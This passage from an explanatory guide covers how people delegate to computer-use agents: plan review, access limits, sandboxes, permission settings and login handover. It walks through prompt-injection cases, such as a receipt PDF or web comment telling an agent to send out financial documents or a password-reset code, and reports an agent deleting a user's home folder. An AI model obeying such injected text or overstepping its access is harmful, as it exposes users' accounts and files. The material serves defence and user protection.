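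Too many questions from an agent would make delegation pointless, so Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), researchers at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, studied when people want to be asked. For *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, they reviewed nine existing agents and refined their conclusions in interviews with eight designers, engineers and researchers. They identified four areas that designers need to consider: how people state a request, what the agent explains, how people control it, and what they believe it can do.

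The team then invited 20 people to try what appeared to be a browser agent but was actually a researcher in another room operating the mouse and keyboard. This method, known as Wizard of Oz, lets researchers stage any behaviour they want to study, including mistakes. About half booked holiday accommodation and the rest shopped online. Each person had six tasks: one went smoothly, one contained an ambiguity, one sent the agent into a loop, one ended with the wrong choice, one involved spending money, and one involved contacting another person.

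What participants wanted to see and control depended heavily on the situation.

| Situation | Explanation they wanted | Control they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| A specific goal and little risk | A short summary at the end | Little or no contact until the agent finishes |
| Exploring options | Suggestions and alternatives along the way | A say wherever there is a real choice |
| An unfamiliar website | Each step as it happens | Pauses to confirm that all is well |
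| A purchase, message or other step with serious consequences | A clear warning of what is about to happen | Permission before the final step |

The least obvious reason to go through a task step by step is that the website is unfamiliar. One participant imagined registering a bus card for the first time. Little could go wrong, but he would still want to take it one step at a time because he would not know what a normal registration looked like. People who do not program may often be in this position, and an agent that explains its actions only when money is at stake would not help them.

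Participants disagreed about whether the agent should guess when a request was ambiguous. Some were happy for it to guess if the possible meanings would lead to similar results, or if it could find the answer in their calendar with their permission. Others objected to guesses, especially while they were still exploring. One pointed out that if the agent picked one of two products with similar names, he might never learn that the other existed, and so might not notice a wrong guess.

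All 20 participants worked at a large technology company and already knew something about computer-use agents. They also described what they would like, which may differ from what they would tolerate when busy. The study is therefore better evidence that preferences vary with the task than of how many ordinary customers want each kind of help.

Agents do not yet reliably ask for missing information, even when they clearly need it. Some tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* include a simulated user who can supply missing facts. In one, an application for a document required for a US exchange visa lacked financial evidence. Weaker agents submitted the incomplete application without asking the user for the evidence.

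### Reading the plan before the agent starts

Plan review gives people another chance to correct a misunderstanding. The agent lists its proposed steps, and the person reviews them and can edit them before work begins. Some of the people Cheng and colleagues interviewed wanted a plan every time, to check that the agent had understood them. Others wanted one only for long, risky or unfamiliar tasks.

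Gaole He and colleagues tested whether plan review works. They analyzed data from 248 people recruited online, who each used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights, arranging a television repair and paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, while others had to accept it. Within each group, some could correct the agent's actions one at a time, while others let it run by itself. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model at the time, and worked in a simulation with no real money.

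Three of the agent's original plans were correct and three were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. The researchers counted their trust as "calibrated" if they trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. On average, participants' trust was calibrated about 50% of the time, whether or not they could edit the plans.

Someone who trusted all six plans would get exactly that score, and most participants came close to trusting them all. Among those who could not edit the plans, 81–97% trusted each correct plan, but only 3–21% distrusted each flawed one. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans were convincing because they were neatly numbered and covered most of what the task required.

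Editing improved the plan in only one task, making two currency exchanges. The original plan put both exchanges in a single step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped one. The share of people who got the right result rose from zero without editing to 10–13% with it. Most people missed the problem or failed to fix it, even though a tutorial had explained the one-action limit.

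Editing made results worse for the three plans that were already correct. For example, when people could change the plan for setting an alarm, the share of correct results fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. People who edited plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plan.

A correct plan did not guarantee a correct result. Of 717 cases with a top-rated plan, 235 still ended wrongly, nearly always because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a usable action. In a task about a trip to Japan, for instance, the plan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, a mistake nobody could have found by reading the plan. Only 6% of people got the right result on that task when everything was automatic, compared with 23% when they could correct the agent's actions but not its plan.

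The agent's error rates are now out of date. The currency flaw also depended on a rule peculiar to the experiment, and participants had only a bonus of a few pence at stake. The way they read the plans is more likely to apply to current agents, because current models write even more convincing prose. A person who asks only whether a plan looks sensible will probably approve it. Comparing the plan with a written list of requirements may work better, although He and colleagues did not test that, and the person would need to write the list beforehand.

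### The travel refund as a usable brief

Suppose an airline cancelled someone's flight and they want the fare back. The left-hand column below, read from top to bottom, is a complete brief they could paste into a chat.

| Line in the brief | Ambiguity it removes |
|---|---|
| Claim a refund from the airline for my cancelled flight from Manchester to Lisbon on 14 August. | Which trip it was, and whether to claim from the airline, the travel insurer or an employer |
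| I haven't claimed yet. The booking and the cancellation notice are in my email folder "Lisbon". | Whether to start a claim or chase an old one, and where to find the facts |
| Claim the full £186, which includes £30 for a suitcase. | Whether "refund" covers the extras |
| I want the money back on the card I paid with. Don't accept a voucher or another flight. | What form the refund should take |
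| Use the airline's own website, not a claims company. | Whether the agent may use a service that keeps a share of the money |
| Don't change or cancel my November booking with the same airline. | Whether the agent may touch other bookings in the account |
| If the amounts don't match, or the form asks for something you can't find, ask me. Don't guess. | What to do about missing or conflicting information |
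| Check for new emails from the airline, then show me the completed form before you submit it. | Whether the first information found is final, and whether the agent may send the claim by itself |
| You're finished when the airline has confirmed the claim. Give me the reference number, the amount and the expected payment date. | Whether "sorted out" means that the form is filled in, that the airline has the claim, or that the money has arrived |

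A brief that covers the goal, limits, preferences, forbidden actions and finishing point takes several minutes to write. If an airline's claim form takes five minutes to fill in, the person may as well do it themselves. Writing the brief becomes worthwhile if the receipts are scattered over dozens of emails, or if the person can reuse most of it for other claims.

The line about November is the hardest to come up with, because a person thinking about Lisbon has no particular reason to remember another trip. They could instead write the first line and add, "Before you start, ask me about anything you would otherwise have to guess, and give me options where you can." They can then choose some of the details instead of having to remember them. However, an agent may not notice that it is guessing, so people should still write down anything that involves money, other people or a step that is hard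 to undo.

The brief also helps the person review the plan. Someone reading quickly might approve "Request a refund or travel credit", but comparing it with the brief's line about vouchers shows that it is wrong. The person should also check for requirements the plan leaves out, such as showing them the form before submitting it.

Telling the agent to leave the November booking alone makes a mistake less likely, but an agent that loses track of this instruction can still cancel the booking if it has access to the account.

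## Limiting what the agent can reach

The refund brief includes an instruction to leave the November booking alone. This is a stated limit, which works only if the model follows it. An enforced limit is built into the software and holds whatever the model does. For example, many airlines let customers open a single booking with its reference number and a surname. An agent that has only the Lisbon reference can claim that refund but can't cancel the November flight unless it finds the November reference in the person's email.

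### Stated and enforced limits

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. A model may issue a command to delete a folder, but the folder is deleted only if the surrounding software carries it out. The paper also notes that a failure during a run can have an earlier cause, such as someone giving the agent broader permissions than it needed.

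Training a model to avoid certain actions is closer to a stated limit than an enforced one. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid trading shares, entering sensitive data and collecting images of faces when it controls a desktop. But *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns people not to rely on this training instead of blocking sensitive apps, because Claude may occasionally overstep. Software that blocks access to other folders would keep a model out of them even if it ignored the instruction "work only in this folder".

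Enforced limits also protect people from an agent's mistakes. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its Codex team, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that this happened most often when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without a sandbox or automatic review. While trying to set up a temporary folder, the model deleted the user's home folder, where personal files normally live. Telling it not to delete anything might not have helped, because the deletion was accidental. A sandbox limited to one project folder should have stopped the command.

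Automatic review is harder to classify because the limit depends on an AI model's judgement about whether to allow a proposed action, and that judgement may be wrong. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") treats this review as separate from the sandbox. The sandbox fixes which files and networks ChatGPT can reach, and the approval setting determines who considers a request to go further. Choosing the automatic reviewer doesn't change the sandbox, but the reviewer can then approve an exception that the person never sees.

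### Where the agent works

Four common places for an agent to work differ in what they expose.

| Place | What the agent can read and change | What the person can see | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen folder, with a sandbox for the agent's code | Everything in that folder | Progress in the chat, then the finished files | Install the desktop app and pick a folder |
| The person's own desktop | Anything the approved programs can open, and whatever is visible on the screen | The programs at work, though sometimes only in background windows | Turn on desktop control, then approve each program |
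| A tab in the person's own browser | Websites the person can use, including accounts they are already signed in to | The page itself, or only progress notes if the tab is hidden | Install an extension, or have an administrator turn the feature on |
| A cloud browser | Public websites, and accounts the person signs in to there | Progress in the chat, and the live page if they take over | Nothing to install, but the person approves sites and signs in again |

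A chosen folder is the easiest of these to understand, but the word "sandbox" can mislead people about how much it covers. In the version of Cowork that ran on the user's own computer, only the code that Claude wrote ran inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer sealed off from the real one). According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, Claude read and edited files outside that machine, and the app enforced the folder limits.

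Cowork now runs new tasks in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, and that environment cannot reach the person's home or company network. It opens local files through the desktop app, and only in folders the person has connected. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* stresses that this isolation does not restrict what Claude can do with the access it has. Claude could still ruin a spreadsheet in a connected folder. Any local file it opens is also processed on Anthropic's servers, which matters to anyone who assumed the files stayed on their computer.

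Claude works on the person's own desktop without a sandbox. It navigates by taking screenshots, so it can read any private message that is open on the screen. It can also change files outside the connected folders through any program the person has approved, and Cowork's usual request before permanent deletion does not apply. If Claude clicks a link in an approved email program, the link may open in Chrome even if the person never approved Chrome. Anthropic can prevent Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening.

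Letting the agent work in a tab in the person's own browser saves the most effort, because it can use accounts that are already signed in. Microsoft gives Copilot Cowork the same access to websites that the person has. It works in a hidden tab in Edge, Microsoft's browser, and normally brings the tab forward only when it needs help, such as with a login. Otherwise, the person follows its progress through short notes such as "Filling expense details". The agent therefore has broad access while the person has a limited view of what it does, though the feature is off until an organisation's administrator enables it.

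Claude's extension for Chrome works on the page the user is viewing, so it is easier to watch. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that Claude may not take even with the user's permission, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting emails. Anthropic does not specify which of these bans the software enforces and which depend on Claude's training.

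A cloud browser cannot use the open tabs, saved passwords or logins on the person's own device. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it can keep working after the person closes their computer, which is convenient but makes it less likely that anyone is watching. It also keeps its own logins for later tasks, so it can gain access to more accounts over time.

Some desktop apps have their own browser, which falls between the last two rows of the table. It runs on the person's computer but is separate from their usual browser. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that the person and the agent see the same page in ChatGPT's version. Claude's version can import logins from the usual browser, which removes much of the separation. When Anthropic introduced it in August 2026, the import left out banking, email and single sign-on sites unless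 the person added them, according to *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*. By November, Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* said that every site starts selected and the person must clear the ones they don't want. Anthropic labels the banking and email sites and lists them first, but someone who continues without changing the selection will import the logins for every site.

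People do not always choose where an agent works. Claude tries a connected app first, then a browser, and controls the screen only if neither will do. ChatGPT likewise decides when to use its cloud browser. Anyone who wants to keep an agent out of a particular place should therefore block its access before the task starts.

### Folder, app and website settings

Folder access is the simplest setting to get right. Anthropic suggests making a dedicated working folder and keeping backups of important files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* advises granting access only to the files the task needs. However, people can easily grant too much access, because selecting the whole Documents folder takes no more clicks than selecting one folder inside it and saves them from working out which files the task needs.

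Connected apps, such as email, calendars and online storage, are more confusing because they involve two separate decisions. Connecting an account gives the agent a way in, and the permission setting determines what it may do there without asking. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four options:

- "Always ask" requires approval before ChatGPT reads anything or makes a change.
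- "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but requires approval for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets it take actions that OpenAI's system considers low-risk, and applies unless another setting overrides it.
- "Allow all actions" removes the extra approval requests. OpenAI labels it an elevated risk and offers it only for some individual apps and accounts.

Setting a stricter permission leaves the account connected, so someone who has finished with an app has to disconnect it separately. This is easy to forget because nothing in the chat will look different.

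Anthropic lets people choose a setting for each of Claude's tools, so they can treat reading email differently from sending it. "Blocked" stops Claude from using a tool in any mode, while the other settings mainly affect whether Claude asks first. "Always ask" is less strict than it sounds, because it covers only the chosen tool, and Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking. For a person who never wants the agent to send email, "Blocked" is clearer and leaves no request to approve by accident.

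OpenAI has three settings for websites in its cloud browser:

| Setting | What happens at a new website | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | The person reviews every request for access | Asking is the default |
| Auto approve | ChatGPT reviews the web address and pauses only if it seems unsafe | An available option |
| Always allow | ChatGPT can open every website | Not recommended |

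People can also allow or block particular sites, and those choices override the general setting. Even on an allowed site, the agent still needs separate approval for important actions, such as payments.

The default suits someone booking one hotel through one website. For research across dozens of sites, it would produce a long run of similar requests, and the survey by Salerno and colleagues suggests that people stop reading those. "Auto approve" would be a reasonable compromise for public pages. However, checking the address can't guarantee that everything on the page is safe, since even a well-known shopping site contains thousands of reviews written by strangers.

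A setting may also cover less than its name suggests. Cowork's controls for internet access, for example, do not apply to its web search, its tool for fetching web pages, or Claude in Chrome, so restricting "network access" does not necessarily take the agent offline.

Strict defaults make an agent less convenient to use. The journalist Barry Collins tried desktop control for TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*. He allowed ChatGPT to use any program but kept the default permissions, and found that it still asked before opening programs or writing files, "to an almost irritating level". He decided to tolerate this for the reassurance, allow all programs only for a specific job, and turn the setting off as soon as the job was done. This is sensible, but it depends on the user remembering to change the setting when their attention has already moved elsewhere.

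### Why limits help against prompt injection

An agent reads its user's request along with web pages, emails and documents written by other people. Chen and colleagues call this input "mixed-trust" because it can contain the user's wishes, harmless text and material from an attacker. In a prompt injection, the agent obeys instructions in the outside text. For example, a user may ask for a summary of their inbox, and one email may contain text meant to make the agent move money.

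The attacker only has to put text where an agent that already has access will read it. They don't need the person's password or any access to the person's computer. The person may never see the text, because the agent reads the email or page for them.

Anthropic identifies two conditions for a successful attack. The agent must be able to read content from sources the person does not trust, and it must be able to take an action that could harm the person. Removing either ability makes an attack much harder.

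Which condition to remove depends on the task. An agent that summarises incoming email has to read messages from strangers, so the person can instead block it from sending messages or changing accounts. An agent that reorganises private notes has to edit files but doesn't need email or the web. Some tasks, such as answering customers' emails, require the agent both to read messages from strangers and to send replies, so restrictions alone can't make them safe.

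Access limits work even if an attack fools the model and the person isn't watching. If an attacker injects an instruction to make a bank transfer but the agent cannot reach the bank, the transfer cannot happen. An on-screen warning, by contrast, helps only if someone sees it, understands it and reacts before the agent acts.

Limits on access don't protect what the agent can still reach. An agent that can edit one spreadsheet can still put wrong figures in it after reading a malicious document. Even without permission to edit, an agent can expose private information it reads if it has any way to pass it on. The limits therefore restrict how much damage the agent can do, but the more access a person grants, the more damage remains possible.

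### The dispute over warnings

In November 2026, Anthropic's help page still advised users to monitor Claude for suspicious actions, ten months after Willison had called that advice unfair to people who do not program. Willison (2025) had made a related complaint about an earlier product, OpenAI's web browser Atlas, writing in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* that its main defence against prompt injection seemed to be a user who carefully watched the agent at all times. Atlas did block its agent from downloading files or using saved passwords, and OpenAI's head of security published a detailed account of the company's defences the day after Willison's post.

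The companies give these warnings partly because no single safeguard catches every attack. Anthropic trains Claude to recognise malicious instructions, scans outside content before Claude reads it, and automatically checks many of the actions Claude proposes. An attack that gets past one layer may fail at the next. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, instructions from a website cannot authorise ChatGPT to share information or take a sensitive action on the person's behalf. ChatGPT asks for confirmation immediately before it sends sensitive information, even if the person has already approved the site.

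Both companies admit that some attacks may still succeed, so leaving out the warning would be misleading. Willison credits Anthropic for being honest about this, because no company can guarantee that its filters will stop every future attack. He objects only to making users responsible for spotting attacks.

Anthropic has since made that job easier. It now advises people to watch for Claude opening files or websites they didn't mention, or the task growing beyond the request, rather than expect to check every command. Someone who has never used a terminal can do this for a folder of holiday photos, provided the trace includes the file names, but may find it hard on an unfamiliar website.

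More seriously, people are often not watching at all. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can monitor a scheduled task in real time. It also warns that when Claude works without pausing for approval, Claude could act on malicious instructions before the person notices. Even the professional developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched their agents live. Watching may catch an occasional attack, but it is too unreliable to be a main defence.

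Anthropic nevertheless holds users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including purchases, published content and sent messages. This strengthens Willison's objection, because a person could be held responsible for an attack they had no realistic chance of recognising. The providers' layers of protection are worth having, and the warning should stay, but advice about limiting access is fairer to ordinary users. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* tells people to keep financial records, passwords and personal data out of any folder Claude can open. They can do that once, before they start, without knowing what an attack looks like.

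### Thirty receipts

In one of Anthropic's examples for Cowork, a person puts receipts in a folder and asks for a formatted expense report. With 30 receipts, the agent has to read 30 files and create one spreadsheet. If the person gathers the receipts and submits the report, the agent needs access to nothing else, except perhaps the employer's expense rules.

A hurried user might grant much more, because broad access avoids both preparation and interruptions.

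| Access | Least needed | What a hurried user might grant | What the extra access exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | A new folder containing copies of the 30 receipts and the expense rules | The whole Documents folder | Tax returns, contracts and anything else stored there |
| Email | None, because the person saves the receipts themselves | The whole mailbox, with permission to act without asking | Private messages, text from strangers, and the power to write to other people |
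| Websites | None, because the person submits the report | Every website, in a browser that is already signed in | The expense system, plus any other account open in that browser |
| Desktop | Off | Any program | Files outside the folder and whatever is on the screen |

Suppose one of the receipts is a PDF from an unfamiliar seller, and it contains text meant to make the agent send out the person's financial documents. With the hurried settings, the agent has the documents and an email account to send them from, so nothing in its access prevents this, though its safeguards may. With the least access, the agent finds no tax returns in the folder and has no mailbox, even if the person is just as inattentive.

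The agent needs permission to create the spreadsheet, so it could still enter a wrong amount or leave out a receipt, with or without an attacker. The smaller folder also doesn't keep the receipts private from the provider. In Cowork, Claude processes them on Anthropic's servers, and a receipt may show a home address or part of a card number. The agent may also have web search. If some receipts are in euros, the person can put the exchange rate in the folder so that the agent doesn't need to look it up.

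If 25 of the receipts are attachments in a crowded inbox, a person might spend longer finding and saving them than typing the amounts into a spreadsheet, and would then have little reason to delegate. They could instead connect the mailbox to Claude, leave the tool for reading email available so Claude can find the receipts, and block the tools for sending and deleting.

This arrangement is a fair compromise for many people, but it lets the agent read far more than the 25 receipts, including private correspondence and anything a stranger has sent. Once the agent has saved the receipts to the new folder, the person should disconnect the mailbox and start a separate task to compile the report. An instruction such as "look only at receipts" is still worth including in the first request, because it is easy to add and the agent will probably follow it.

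## Handing over a login

Many tasks worth delegating, such as checking an electricity bill or an airline booking, usually require signing in to an account, which an agent in a cloud browser cannot do alone. In a login handover, the agent pauses at the sign-in page, the person enters the credentials, and the agent continues in the signed-in account.

After a successful login, a website gives the browser a small file called a session cookie. The browser sends it back with each request so that the user doesn't have to enter the password again at every click. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that such a cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor (an extra proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone). A product can therefore hide a password from an agent and still give the agent full access to the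 account.

### From the sign-in page to the open account

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT Work to compare tariffs on their electricity supplier's website. The agent opens the site in its cloud browser and pauses at the sign-in page. A separate AI model then checks the sign-in request and where the login details will be sent for signs of phishing (a fake page that collects passwords). ChatGPT shows the person the web address and a preview of the form, and they can inspect the live page before continuing.

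The person types their username and password into the form, along with a second-factor code if the supplier requires one. OpenAI promises that the model cannot see the username or password and that ChatGPT does not store them. Both are still sent to the remote browser, which OpenAI runs, so the person has to trust the company to handle them properly on the way. The promise doesn't mention the code, but this probably matters less because such codes usually expire within minutes.

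Once the supplier accepts the login, the agent resumes and can read whatever the account contains.

| Step | What the model can see | What OpenAI handles | What the website can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches the sign-in page | The page | The address and the form, which the second model checks | A visitor who has not identified themselves |
| The person enters the username and password | Neither of them | Both, on their way through the remote browser | Both |
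| The person enters a code | OpenAI makes no specific promise | The code, on its way through the remote browser | The code |
| The agent resumes | Every account page it opens | Those pages, under the person's ChatGPT data settings, and the session cookie | The account holder's session, arriving from a cloud browser |

### Different ways past the sign-in page

When ChatGPT agent, now retired, reached a login, it asked the person to take over its remote browser. They then clicked and typed on the real website through a window in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the product took no screenshots until the person handed control back. The agent then tried to continue, though it sometimes had to restart the run or ask again. The person could also use takeover to deal with almost any other obstacle, including a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from software), because they could do anything the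 page allowed.

ChatGPT Work was much stricter at first. In July 2026 its cloud browser accepted no credentials, did not work with password managers, and stopped the task if a website required a login. This protected people's accounts but ruled out any task that needed one. On 25 August OpenAI added the sign-in form for Plus and Pro subscribers, along with support for password managers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). As a fallback, the person can still take over through a link to the live browser, which ChatGPT provides if it gets stuck or the person asks.

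Copilot Cowork often needs no handover because the person is already signed in to many of their work accounts in their own Edge browser. Microsoft lists four events that bring Cowork's hidden tab forward: a CAPTCHA, a second-factor code that the person must enter, an expired session, and an account that is locked or needs a new password. If the person can't get past the obstacle, Cowork stops and reports what it left unfinished. The cookies and passwords stay on the person's device. The website already recognizes the browser, so it is probably less likely to block the agent or distinguish it from the person.

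Password managers offer another design, in which neither the person nor the agent types the password. MacRumors (2026) reported the launch of 1Password for Claude in July. It works on Macs with Claude's Chrome extension, and 1Password describes the process in detail:

1. Claude names the website it wants to sign in to, and can add a short reason.
2. The 1Password app shows the person a prompt with a matching login already selected. They can approve it, choose another or refuse.
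3. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the password and any one-time code and submits the form.
4. If the login fails, 1Password clears the fields before Claude looks at the page again.

Claude receives the title of the saved login, the username, the websites saved with it, and whether the attempt succeeded. 1Password fills a login only on a page that matches one of those websites. This is an advantage over typing, because a person in a hurry can easily overlook one wrong letter in an address.

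The person also skips the second-factor step. In 1Password's own example, a business owner asks Claude for a revenue summary and approves the login, and 1Password supplies both the password and the code. Passkeys, which replace passwords with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN on the person's device, don't work with this feature. The programmer Flavio Copes, in *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords*, explains that a passkey is meant to prove that a person is present at login, which an agent cannot do. He also describes an early version of a tool for developers from Bitwarden, another password manager. It hands the password to a program on the computer instead of filling in the page.

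People who use a password manager depend on the company behind it. In November 2026, an attacker used a 1Password employee's hijacked account on GitHub, a site for storing code, to copy some customers' names, email addresses and last sign-in times. According to Help Net Security's *1Password breached through hijacked employee GitHub account, customer names and emails stolen* (2026), the company said the attacker never had access to the contents of customers' vaults. It told customers to be wary of unexpected messages about 1Password, since the stolen details could make fake ones more convincing.

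OpenAI's Dots, which are agents with ongoing responsibilities, also sign in with saved passwords that the model cannot see, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. The person no longer has to come back to type anything when a Dot reaches a sign-in page. Plus subscribers now have Dots too, so this design reaches ordinary customers.

| Design | Who enters the password | Where the session stays | What brings the person back to the login |
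|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent's takeover (2025) | The person, on the live page | OpenAI's remote browser | The end of the session |
| ChatGPT Work's sign-in form | The person, in a separate form | OpenAI's remote browser | The end of the session |
| Copilot Cowork | Nobody, if the account is already open | The person's own Edge | The end of the session, a CAPTCHA, a second factor or a locked account |
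| 1Password for Claude | 1Password, after the person approves | The person's own Chrome | The next sign-in page |

### What the password protects and what the session grants

Hiding the password from the model is worth the effort because, as Copes notes, anything a model reads can end up in a reply, a log or a screenshot. A prompt injection could also make the model type the password into a form on another site. Anyone who has the password can log in from anywhere and try it on the person's other accounts.

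An agent that is already logged in to a person's account doesn't need the password. It can read what the person can read and change most of what they can change. Some websites ask for the password again before a sensitive step, such as changing an email address, but each website decides this for itself. Under "accepted risks", 1Password says its guarantees cover storing, approving, delivering and filling in credentials, but not the agent's behaviour once a session exists. From then on, the person relies on the agent's own safeguards, such as a request for confirmation before a purchase.

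The advertised time limits are easy to misread because they apply to 1Password's temporary copy of the login, not to how long the website keeps Claude signed in. 1Password destroys the copy when the task ends, or after nine hours at the latest. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* reports that access "ends when the task is complete", which is true of the copy. But if the website keeps people signed in for a month, Claude may be able to return in the third week without reaching a sign-in page, and so without a prompt from 1Password.

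A logged-in email account is especially risky because it can be used to get into other accounts. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that is arranging a group dinner and finds a web page containing a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to an attacker's website. The attacker may then be able to open a different account with the code, without ever learning the Gmail password.

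Many connected apps use a token, a digital key that allows only certain kinds of access and that the person can cancel without changing their password. Copes prefers tokens where they exist, and OpenAI recommends using a connected app instead of the browser if the app can do the job. But Copes says banks and airlines don't offer tokens for personal accounts, so the agent has to use the login page.

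*Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) proposes similar limits for websites. In its example, a user called Alice has three agents that she trusts to different degrees. She asks an authorisation service for a session key for one agent and gives that agent's trust level. The service looks up how long a key for that level should last and releases the key only to an agent from the right group. Alice could then let a less trusted agent into a website briefly without giving it her own login.

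Payments already have something similar. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Wallet was introduced in November for some American subscribers. It supplies a substitute for the card details when the agent checks out, and the person authorises each purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. An ordinary login session has no equivalent. It covers the whole account and stays open after the task is finished.

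### Why people leave sessions open

ChatGPT Work keeps a signed-in session for later tasks until it expires or the person clears it, so the person doesn't have to repeat the handover. Otherwise, someone who checks the same sales figures every morning would need to find the password and wait for a code each time. This matters even more for scheduled tasks, which might stop at the sign-in page when nobody is there to help.

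Staying signed in gives later tasks access they may not need. A person signs in for one purpose, but the session is still open when the agent works on something unrelated the next week. If the agent misunderstands that task or follows instructions on a malicious page, it can reach every account that is still open. Open accounts tend to accumulate because people sign in to complete a task, but nothing in the task requires them to sign out.

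The session is also hard to see because it runs on a remote computer. A tester for the technology site MacStories signed in to two websites through ChatGPT on his iPhone and could then also use them through ChatGPT on his Mac. Anyone who broke into his ChatGPT account could presumably send the agent to the same two websites, so the password and second factor on that account also protect his accounts on those sites. Since September, ChatGPT's settings have included a security history that lists the time, location and device of recent sign-ins to the OpenAI account, which makes break-ins easier to notice.

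### When signing in fails

The day after OpenAI introduced the sign-in form, MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reported mixed results. The tester had a use for the feature because he spends a lot of time on websites that require a login, checking visitor statistics and whether sponsors have booked podcast slots.

He could not get it to work at all in Safari on his Mac. Some websites' security measures prevented him from logging in. At other times the cloud browser prompted him to take over, but the screen was frozen or the login panel never appeared.

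The iPhone worked better. On a website with a plain username and password, a login sheet appeared, he signed in, and the agent found the answers he wanted. On Apple's dashboard for affiliate links, he had to take over and solve several CAPTCHAs to log in. The agent then collected and analysed the data he had asked for. He concluded that the feature was excellent for anyone who could log in, but that logging in was still too frustrating.

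This was one person trying a handful of websites just after the launch, so it gives no failure rate, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the faults since. OpenAI can't fix all of them by itself, because it acknowledges that each website decides whether to allow the cloud browser. A website that works normally in the person's own browser may still refuse the cloud one.

The worst part for someone with little technical knowledge may be that these failures look alike. A missing login panel could mean that the website blocks agents, the page is slow, or ChatGPT has a fault. People who blame themselves, as some of Shome and colleagues' first-time users did, will probably try the login again, even if no attempt could succeed.

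Password managers avoid some of these problems and add others. To use 1Password for Claude, a person needs a Mac, two desktop apps, two browser extensions and subscriptions to both products. If the web address saved with a login doesn't match the sign-in page, 1Password may not suggest the right login. While Claude controls the browser, the person can't use the 1Password extension to sign in to anything else. Each of these restrictions has a sound reason or an easy remedy, but a newcomer may run into several in the first ten minutes.

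### Passwords in the chat

The chat box keeps working even when the takeover screen is frozen, so the obvious thing to try while the agent waits is typing "my username is … and my password is …" into the chat. This may work, depending on the product and the website. Copes believes most people paste their password the first time, though he gives no figures.

OpenAI tells people never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into the conversation. The model reads a pasted password and the chat history saves it, so the person loses the protection the sign-in form is meant to provide. Deleting the message afterwards does not fully fix the problem. With the old ChatGPT agent, OpenAI could take up to 90 days to remove a deleted chat from its systems. Someone who has pasted a password should change it on the website.

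The products can also make the rule less clear. Microsoft says that Copilot Cowork asks in the chat for information such as an address or "a confirmation code", but brings the browser forward for a login or a second-factor code. The confirmation code may be a booking reference, which is harmless to share, but someone who has just received six digits by text message may not see the difference between the two kinds of code. A clearer rule would be that people enter any code that proves their identity only on the sign-in page, whatever the agent asks for.

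Warnings alone probably won't keep passwords out of the chat, because people paste their passwords when something goes wrong, even if they read the warning earlier. It would be more reliable to have a sign-in form that works and an agent that explains plainly when a website has blocked it, so that the person can do that step in their own browser.

### Does the pause improve oversight?

The pause for a login has some value as a check. It alerts a user who may have stopped paying attention and shows which website the agent is trying to sign in to. A user who asked for a comparison of electricity tariffs can tell at once that something is wrong if the agent tries to sign in to a shop. This takes no technical knowledge, because people are used to login pages.

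However, the pause comes before the agent has done anything in the account. The person learns where the agent is going but very little about what it will do there. They are also busy finding a password or solving a CAPTCHA. These tasks check who they are or whether they are human, and don't require them to think about what the agent will do next. 1Password's prompt can include a reason for the request, but the agent writes that reason, and 1Password treats it as an untrusted claim.

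The timing of the pauses also has little to do with risk. Copilot Cowork can enter a payroll system without pausing if the person logged in that morning, but it brings the tab forward for a library account whose session has expired. Someone who has imported their logins into Claude's built-in browser may see no sign-in page for weeks.

On balance, the pause mostly marks when the person gives the agent authority. It would improve oversight more if the form also showed what the agent planned to do in the account and offered to sign out when the task was finished. The person could then decide whether to allow the plan and whether to end the session afterward, while still thinking about the account.

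Nobody appears to have published a user study of how people share credentials with agents. The two closest studies don't cover passwords or logins. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gave 20 students a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw and examined how their trust varied with the privacy, stakes and reversibility of a task. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent of this kind. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) surveyed people recruited online about sharing personal information, and randomly assigned them to imagine either an AI or a human doing the sharing.

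Researchers could run an experiment that gives people test accounts and makes some sign-ins fail. They could count how many participants paste the password into the chat, how many notice a false web address, and how many sessions are still open a week later. Until someone does this, claims about what most people do with their passwords, including Copes's, are educated guesses.

### One utility account, two endings

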